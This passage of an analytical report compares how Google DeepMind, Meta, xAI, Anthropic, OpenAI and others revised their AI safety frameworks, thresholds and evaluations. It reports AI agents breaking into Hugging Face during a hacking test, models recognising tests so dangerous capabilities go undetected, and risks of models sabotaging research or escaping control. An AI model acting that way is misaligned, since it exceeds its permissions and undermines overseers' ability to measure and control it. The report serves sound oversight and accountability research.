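Every coder except Zhu was a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude coded all 710 commitments first. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and checked a sample of 45 from the rest, which led to one correction. Claude repeated the coding three times without seeing the earlier codes. For 249 commitments, at least one of these repetitions differed from Zhu's coding. Zhu re-examined all 249, had Claude recode them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements.

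As a final check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the direction of a change, both models' agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.92. On whether the developer had announced the change, it was 0.59 for one model and 0.60 for the other, below the 0.667 that the scale's inventor considers the minimum even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced". The overall percentages differed less than these scores suggest. On the strict reading, 58 per cent of the sampled changes were silent by Zhu's codes, and 52 and 55 per cent by the models' codes.

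The lenient figure was less stable. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, and the share of weakenings from 77 to 75 per cent. The direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for silence.

Agreement among models of one family is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, because the models may misread the text in the same way. Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis and decided the disputed cases. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the developers in the study. Excluding it would lower the share of weakenings from 75 to 67 per cent, so there is no sign that the coding favoured it. Zhu has published the files, the rules and every code, so other researchers can have people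 repeat the work.

### Google DeepMind loosens its framework, then tightens it

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026. The second revision, from version 2.0 to 3.0 in September 2025, changed the threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 set the threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 replaced the 2020-2024 baseline with "historical rates" and removed the 2x figure.

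Google DeepMind had offered "2x" only as an example, so removing the baseline years may matter more. If progress in 2025 was already 1.5 times as fast as before, including 2025 in the historical rate raises the acceleration needed to reach the threshold. The opening words of the definition also changed, from "Can or has been used" to "Has been used". Under a literal reading, a model that could speed up research no longer reaches this level until someone has used it to do so.

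In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the threshold definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest measures. Narrowing the definitions to the worst threats is defensible, but a definition also lost its only number, which a reader would not expect from the word "sharpened".

The change to the research threshold was one of several. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers scored both versions. These are some of the changes that lowered Google DeepMind's scores.

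| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One, without them |
| Monitoring after release | Lists sources such as misuse incidents and further testing | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |
| Safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Other developers' models | No provision | The added risk relative to competitors can help justify deployment |
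| Who decides | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

Zhu coded 17 commitments in this revision as weakened, removed or relocated, and Google DeepMind's account did not fully announce any of them.

The next revision, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, moved some precautions to an earlier point. It introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that arise below the existing critical thresholds. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and models that act against their developers' intentions. A model that reaches one of them must go through an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.

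An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds that the company committed to stronger security for models that could be misused, including protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Unlike the 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the new edition has a separate section on governance.

Zhu found ten strengthenings, eleven additions and six weakenings in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. Among the developers that Zhu assessed without a redline, Google DeepMind disclosed its revision best. It fully announced 14 of the 27 changes, including eight of the strengthenings but none of the weakenings. The numbers are small, but this is the clearest instance of a developer announcing strengthenings more openly than weakenings.

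Someone who compares version 3.1 only with version 3.0 will also miss what the company did not restore. Version 3.1 still allows Google DeepMind to consider other developers' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The company reasons that its own model adds little danger if equally capable models are already available with few safeguards. That may be true of one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

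Version 3.1 also allows Google DeepMind to move its "alert thresholds", the warning signs that a model may soon reach a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, the company may update the threshold. This is sensible if the first threshold was too low. But, as with the brick allowance at Hunterston B, the limit moves only after something has exceeded it, so the evidence for each new threshold matters a great deal.

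### Meta: a firm rule replaced by a longer framework

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework set out two levels of serious risk, high and critical, and the instruction for a model at the high level was "Do not release". Version 2, from April 2026, changed the instruction to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta stated the change in its changelog, so Zhu coded it as an announced weakening.

The practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests. Under version 1.1, Meta already had to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate, which implied that it might release the model afterwards. Version 2 requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Zhu therefore flagged the change as mixed, and it is one of the 54 mixed changes that the coding rule counts as weakenings. An employee who wants to release a high-risk model now starts from a list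 of conditions instead of a default prohibition.

Another change in the same revision made the framework more cautious by lowering the threshold. Under version 1.1, a model met Meta's threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a dangerous scenario. A model that gave a terrorist major help could fall below that threshold if a search engine or a rival's model offered the same help. The renamed *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lowers the requirement to whether the model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

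The new framework also increases the number of risk areas from two to three by adding loss of control over AI systems. Meta now promises to publish a report on its tests and safeguards with each closed or open release of a frontier model. It also promises to publish a description of how it intends each model to behave and the results of tests against that description. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous".

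The evidence supports Meta on the number of commitments and the breadth of the threshold, but Meta's commitment to stop work is less clear than before. The introduction to version 2 omits the earlier promise to stop developing a critical-risk model that Meta cannot make safe, and refers only to a table of measures.

Meta had also changed version 1.1 without giving it a new number. In a copy from March 2025, the company had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so models that only equalled the most capable existing ones were no longer covered. Another edit in the same file changed what triggers Meta's commitment not to release a model. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling, and the two Meta edits were the only material ones.

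### xAI: no changelog and fewer numbers

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version that August. In the draft it committed itself to having outside specialists test its safeguards. In the final version it wrote only that it "may" give vetted specialists or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also said xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, where the final version said it "may" do so.

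Stelling and colleagues also report that the final version omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded the draft's thresholds. A company should explain why it dropped a threshold just after its model passed it, and xAI published no explanation.

Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered xAI's scores. Zhu counted changes in the same revision more fully and found 17 weakenings, but also 10 strengthenings and 7 additions. Zhu used several of Stelling and colleagues' examples to calibrate the coding, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

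In June 2026 xAI removed from its framework a rule that outsiders could check. Under that rule, xAI would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. The new text refers to criteria for each risk, with "a margin of security", but gives no number.

Anyone with the test result could check whether xAI had kept the old rule, but only xAI can say whether a model meets the new criteria. The old rule offered little protection, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have passed, and well-chosen criteria could be stricter. xAI again published no account of the revision.

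Naver, a South Korean technology company, also dropped a numerical threshold, but it announced the change. Its 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. In a press release on the new version, Naver said it had replaced this single performance criterion with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact. Zhu coded the change as an announced weakening. Naver's reason is relevant, since a sixfold gain in performance may mean little for a harmless product. However, the fixed trigger had the advantage that nobody needed to decide when it applied.

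### Public text and internal practice

All these counts describe documents, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a developer may strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the published text, or do the reverse. They also scored only whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether it was a good one, so a developer with a badly placed threshold could still score well. A developer may also not keep its commitments. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

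The caution applies to improvements as much as to weakenings. Meta's 57 additions are promises to act, and the text doesn't show how well Meta will keep them. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published, so a weaker text reduces accountability even if the company's engineers keep working as before.

The scores also help to explain who weakened the most. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18, and OpenAI was second at 33. In Zhu's data, Anthropic and OpenAI also have the largest shares of weakenings among the existing commitments they changed, at 88 and 94 per cent respectively. A developer that has made many firm commitments has more to weaken. The data cover only seven developers that revised their frameworks, so this pattern is no more than plausible, but it is a reason not to read a large share of weakenings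 as a sign that a developer has become less careful than its competitors.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, compares what AI developers promise with what they do. Its tracker, Watchtower, records apparent violations of companies' safety policies and changes to those policies, including unannounced changes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* uses the tracker to describe how companies avoid their commitments by interpreting a rule narrowly, ignoring it or rewriting it. She concludes that companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

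The tracker can reveal a quiet edit soon after it happens, and it covers companies' conduct, which a comparison of texts cannot. It is less useful for judging how common such behaviour is. Gallagher's examples are cases in which something appeared to have gone wrong. Like accident inquiries, they cannot show how often companies kept to their frameworks when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Zhu used trackers of this kind to find possible revisions but confirmed each one from the developer's own pages or archived copies. Zhu's collection of files ends in July 2026, so the counts exclude later revisions.

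## What Anthropic and OpenAI changed, and the reasons they gave

Zhu's codes show which commitments developers weakened, but not whether they had good reasons to. Judging that requires the wording before and after each change and the developer's reason for it. Anthropic and OpenAI weakened the largest shares of the commitments they changed, and both have published reasons. Anthropic issued nine numbered versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework.

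### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a rising series of capability levels, each with required safeguards. Williams and Freund trace what happened to the promise attached to those levels in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but the assessment is their own.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could do less |
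|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
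| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | To delay work on highly capable models in two situations, both defined by what competitors are doing | In every other situation |

The main promise barely changed between versions 1.0 and 2.0, but the exception became much wider. At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only if someone else was about to cause a disaster. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had thus accepted competition as a reason for weaker safeguards sixteen months before version 3.0. Its changelog for version 2.0 describes the "most notable changes" but does not mention the wider exception, which makes this a silent revision.

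Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both begin by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Few readers noticed the exception to this commitment, because it was in a footnote.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the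 situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing a dangerous model, but since version 3.1 its policy has said that it may still pause whenever it sees fit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* slightly overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic would not stop developing such a model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

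### The fourfold trigger and the sixfold buffer

Version 1.0 also contained something close to an engineer's safety margin. Anthropic had to retest its models whenever their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. It also had to design the tests so that a model that passed would still be below the dangerous level if its effective compute grew sixfold. A model that barely passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still have a 1.5-fold margin left.

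Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but removed the buffer. It also doubled the other testing interval, from three months to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. Without the buffer, a model just below the dangerous level could pass a test and cross that level long before the next test.

Anthropic disclosed both changes and gave its reasons on its policy updates page. It said that the three-month interval had forced teams to run tests frequently when they could have been improving them, and that nobody could yet predict reliably how much more compute would make a model dangerous. The company also admitted that it had not fully followed the old rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and in one subject had not designed its tests to establish the buffer.

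These reasons concern the quality of the tests, and a thorough test twice a year may well be better than a rushed one every quarter. The case for dropping the buffer is weaker. If nobody can say how far a model is from danger, a cautious tester would usually leave a larger buffer, but Anthropic replaced a fixed number with informal estimates. It judged that its lapses had posed minimal risk, but that judgement was about the models it had in 2024.

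By version 3.4, Anthropic had also removed the fourfold trigger. It now publishes a general risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses any newly released model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already covered. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to analyse it after deciding that it poses significantly greater risks. Staff must now judge whether a difference is significant, when before they could calculate whether an increase was fourfold.

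### A security standard narrowed just before it applied

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to be able to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

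Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger that the standard covers. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. For models that automate AI research, it mainly worried that a model might sabotage the company's work from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

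Critics answered that the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff, since it seemed to apply to anyone with access to the systems that process the weights. Outside hackers also commonly break in through an employee's account. The critics found the argument about AI research particularly weak, because a stolen model that speeds up research would be valuable to a less careful developer or a hostile government.

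The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. The company may have complied with the old standard through temporary measures, but outsiders cannot check. A late change can be honest, since developers often learn most about a risk just before they have to act, but a change made eight days before a rule first applies leaves nobody time to object.

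Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, later said that Anthropic's staff had disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. He did not say this was the reason for the amendment. If it played a part, Anthropic's published explanation was incomplete, because the difficulty of preventing a theft does not affect how much harm it would do.

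Anthropic disclosed the change promptly, with a marked-up copy and an explanation, although it called the revision minor. Its argument about weapons is plausible, but it offered little support for its argument about AI research and cited no new evidence for either argument. The AI research part of the exclusion therefore meets the definition of unjustified erosion, at least on the published record.

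### Anthropic's case for version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it was meant to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent.

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world comes from all AI developers together. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

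For Karnofsky, though, the main purpose of the rewrite was to correct design flaws he had seen firsthand. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025.

Karnofsky thought the old policy's worst flaw was that its next level of safeguards was not achievable. People generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers once models reached certain thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without stopping development, potentially for years. He cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that its highest security level was not currently possible. Staff could either work on projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the deadline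 moved.

Karnofsky contrasted this with Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. The old policy required strong resistance to them for certain weapons-related requests. That goal was difficult but attainable, and many departments had to cooperate to reach it. He believes Anthropic would not have reached it without the policy. He concluded that a published goal drives useful work when it is ambitious and achievable, but can otherwise divert effort.

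A second flaw affected the assessment of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, at enormous cost. Karnofsky felt great pressure to find that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decision. He was defending a policy he had designed, but his admission is unflattering to his employer and consistent with analysts' known tendency to search harder for errors in unwelcome results.

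Sean Sullivan made the same complaint about the dose guideline at Los Alamos, although that guideline had also prompted real improvements. It is easier to be honest in an assessment when a bad result has no consequence. Giving the assessment to someone with no stake in the result would also make honesty easier, while keeping the consequence.

Karnofsky also argued that a pause would not persuade anyone. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that stopped work during such uncertainty would look alarmist, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future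 circumstances, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

### What the rewrite added and removed

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's publicly available models and its most significant internal ones. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it relies on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, it has to describe what it knows about those competitors and what it has done to seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then have to approve the report.

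The other main addition was the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has promised to grade its own progress and to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one early success. The company had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks as good as the combined efforts of outside participants in its reward programme. It reported reaching that goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it tested against the participants' results. The completion date and the comparison are public, but Anthropic did the grading.

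The external review requirement is narrower. Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information important to judging the risk. Karnofsky explained that few organisations were both qualified and independent. This was partly because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety nonprofits that might do the reviews, and these employees could become major donors to them. He said the company was trying to arrange regular reviews before they were required.

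The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching, much as the brick allowance at Hunterston B disappeared when it was about to matter. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if the model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its latest model was below this threshold but that ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had by then promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which kept part of the old requirement. But the company no longer had to conclude that it had dealt with the risk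 adequately.

Williams and Freund found no stated reason in version 3.0 for removing radiological and nuclear risks or the references to cyber operations. Anthropic also moved security strong enough to stop theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry, a change that the competition argument does cover.

### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April, May and July 2026, making some requirements stricter and others looser. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explained briefly that the new wording better tracked the danger. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report. It also required that at least 200 employees see the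 full text, instead of all those with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice. Version 3.1 of the policy specified that AI progress had to double, a stricter test than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 addressed a harder case, in which AI progress would have fallen to half its usual pace but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect AI development that speeds itself up. That reason is relevant and openly stated, but a company in that position would still depend on AI for half of its progress. This would create opportunities for sabotage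 that other parts of the policy would have to address.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on how the policy has changed since the previous report, which makes each change easier to follow. The section is less helpful for judging the combined effect of all the changes since 2023, because a report on current risk does not show what Anthropic's earlier rules would have required.

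Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, relays a claim that Anthropic's share filing now describes the revised threshold for accelerated AI research as met. This second-hand claim needs to be checked against the filing. If it is correct, Anthropic's models are "highly capable" under the policy, and the remaining promises to delay could apply.

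### How outsiders judged the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to view it more favourably. Their main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a public promise. They also feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without also adopting the new reports. They suggested that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

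They were reassured that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and weakened only future ones. They valued the new information about internal models and the promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow, or to use the exception and then argue that its model added little danger.

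In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi agreed that Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its promise. But he objected that people had relied on that promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it made future agreements between developers and governments harder. The fact that there was an exception does not fully answer his objection, because Karnofsky himself wrote that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

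In a second post, thezvi described the new policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. He also pointed out that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe what it believes would keep catastrophic risk reliably low, so if its own plan falls short of them, it fails Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic answers that no single company can make the industry safe, which is true but does not explain why Anthropic should not meet each recommendation within its power.

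In late November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily slowed the release and development of its models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks to move technical staff to safety work. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for research on their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

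This supports Anthropic's claim that dropping the commitment did not mean the company would never pause. It also weakens the suggestion that a leading developer cannot realistically slow down alone, although six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind. The delay was Anthropic's choice, so the company can also decide when to end it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025.

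| Subject | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | A model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Critical level | No further development while the risk after safeguards is critical | Safeguards during development as well; development halts until OpenAI has specified ones that meet a Critical standard |
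| Outside access | Continued access for outside researchers and governments | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and evaluators are available |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

Both versions require OpenAI to stop at the Critical level, but they set different conditions for resuming. Under the beta, OpenAI could continue once its safeguards had reduced the risk from critical to high. Under version 2, it must first define a Critical standard and then meet it. Version 2 could be stricter, since OpenAI cannot proceed just by lowering a score. It could also be looser, because OpenAI may write the standard when a model is already close to the threshold and the company knows what it can achieve.

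OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework because it wanted to track only risks that met certain criteria, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Political manipulation often works gradually, so it fits poorly in a framework about sudden catastrophes. But under the beta a high persuasion score could have prevented a release, whereas limits on campaigning apply only once people are using the model. OpenAI made this change without evidence that the risk had fallen.

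Dropping the commitment on outside access is harder to justify. Evidence that OpenAI's models are safe would not be a good reason to drop it, because outside researchers help supply that evidence and are better placed than the company to find what it has missed. OpenAI still works with outside evaluators under version 2, but it decides when their help is needed.

Before using the clause on rivals, OpenAI must confirm that the danger in the wider world has really changed and find that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, at least on disclosure, but they still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's.

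In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and planned to revise its rules. In September the Associated Press reported another pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Both pauses increased caution in response to evidence that OpenAI's methods of containing its agents did not work well enough. Like Anthropic's delay, they were decisions about particular circumstances, and only a change to the framework would commit OpenAI to do the same next time.

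### Competition as a reason for less caution

The main loosenings rest on different kinds of reasons, and some have better support than others.

| Change | Kind of reason | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer testing interval and loss of the buffer, 2024 | Quality of the tests | Rushed tests and unreliable predictions; no estimate of the added risk |
| Anthropic's wider exception, 2024 | Competition | No explanation in the changelog |
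| Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, 2025 | Evidence about risk | Plausible for weapons, weak for AI research |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion, 2025 | Scope of the framework | Stated criteria; no evidence of lower risk |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Competition | Must be established each time OpenAI uses it |
| Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment, 2026 | Competition and distorted incentives | An insider's account of the incentives; a forecast about competitors |

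Outsiders can test a reason based on evidence about risk. If Anthropic says that theft is a smaller danger than jailbreaks, security specialists can argue about how often each succeeds. A reason based on competition is harder to test because it depends on how other companies would react to something that has not happened.

The competition argument is correct only if a careful developer's presence reduces the risk from its rivals by more than the risk it adds itself. Suppose the developer adds 1 percentage point to the annual chance of a catastrophe and its rivals together add 4, for a total of about 5. If the developer stops, its own point disappears, but its rivals may become more dangerous without its research and example. Stopping makes the world less safe if the rivals' contribution rises to 6 points, but safer if it rises to only 4.5.

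Nobody has measured how much risk a developer adds or how much it reduces its rivals' risk. A developer that adds 3 points of risk has to reduce its rivals' risk by more than 3 points to lower the total. The required reduction grows as the developer's own models become more dangerous, and the old promise would have required a pause when the developer's own risk was large.

OpenAI's clause relies on a different argument, that a second system adds little danger when a similar one is already available. This argument, which Google DeepMind also uses, may be true of misuse, but loss of control is different because each developer's system can fail separately. If two systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a much better excuse for weakening safeguards against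 misuse than for weakening safeguards against loss of control.

Accident analyses for nuclear plants have no close equivalent of this reasoning. The amount of powder that escapes from a burning room does not depend on whether another operator maintains its filters, so an analyst who lowered a dose estimate because a competitor's plant was worse would be making a mistake. The closest comparison is the decision to run the plant. EDF's appeal to lost income at Hunterston and President Trump's 2025 order on nuclear regulation both gave reasons for accepting a risk, but neither changed the calculated dose.

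Nuclear operators also have much less need for the argument, because a national regulator sets the same minimum for all of them. An operator that shuts down for repairs does not give its least careful rival control of nuclear safety. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund replied that if regulation is the only real solution, Anthropic must, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation than it had.

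## How AI evaluation thresholds are applied from one model to the next

A developer can become less cautious, or more so, without changing its framework. Whenever it finishes a model, it has to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, and it usually publishes that judgement in a system card, a report that accompanies the release. The evidence is often inconclusive. In that case, a cautious developer treats the model as dangerous until it has evidence to the contrary, while a less cautious one waits for evidence of danger before doing so.

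### AI research tests that stopped working

From Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic kept the same threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic couldn't test this directly, so it set tasks that would take a person between an hour and a week, and chose a limit for each. A model that fails these tasks can't do the job, but one that passes may still lack the judgement and persistence that the job demands over several weeks.

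| Task | Limit | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program, best run | 100× | 73× | 252× | 449× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model, average | 4× | 3× | 17× | 69× |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests passed | 90% | 9% | 69% | 81% |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 6.15 | 5.71 | 5.68 |

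Opus 4 was below the limit on most tasks, but it exceeded the limit on an easier test, removing near-duplicate lines from a file. It succeeded in 33 per cent of trials against a limit of 20 per cent, and Anthropic stopped treating the test as valid for ruling anything out. Six months later, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" the limits. On a separate set of research tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 against a limit of 0.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 acknowledged that the older tasks no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold, since it had passed all but two.

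One of those two was the forecasting task, which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 had passed, so a single failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about low scores: models more often recognise that they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

### Staff opinion in place of tests

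As the tests stopped working, Anthropic relied more on the opinions of its staff. It had also asked researchers about Opus 4, but their answers agreed with the tests. For Opus 4.5, eighteen employees, most among the thirty heaviest users of the company's coding tool, spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. None thought it had reached the threshold, though two, with caveats, called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

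Anthropic's rule was that the survey would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the eighteen participants believed the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity gain was below threefold. Under this rule, a large minority of worried experts, as many as eight, could have said yes without changing the outcome, though the actual answers were much clearer than that.

For Opus 4.6, the main evidence became staff impressions and a survey of sixteen employees. Anthropic reported that none of the sixteen believed the model could automate the job with current or near-future tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic had reached that result. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer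 as one who put it at zero. Five of the sixteen at first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four changed to the lowest answer and the fifth never answered the question directly.

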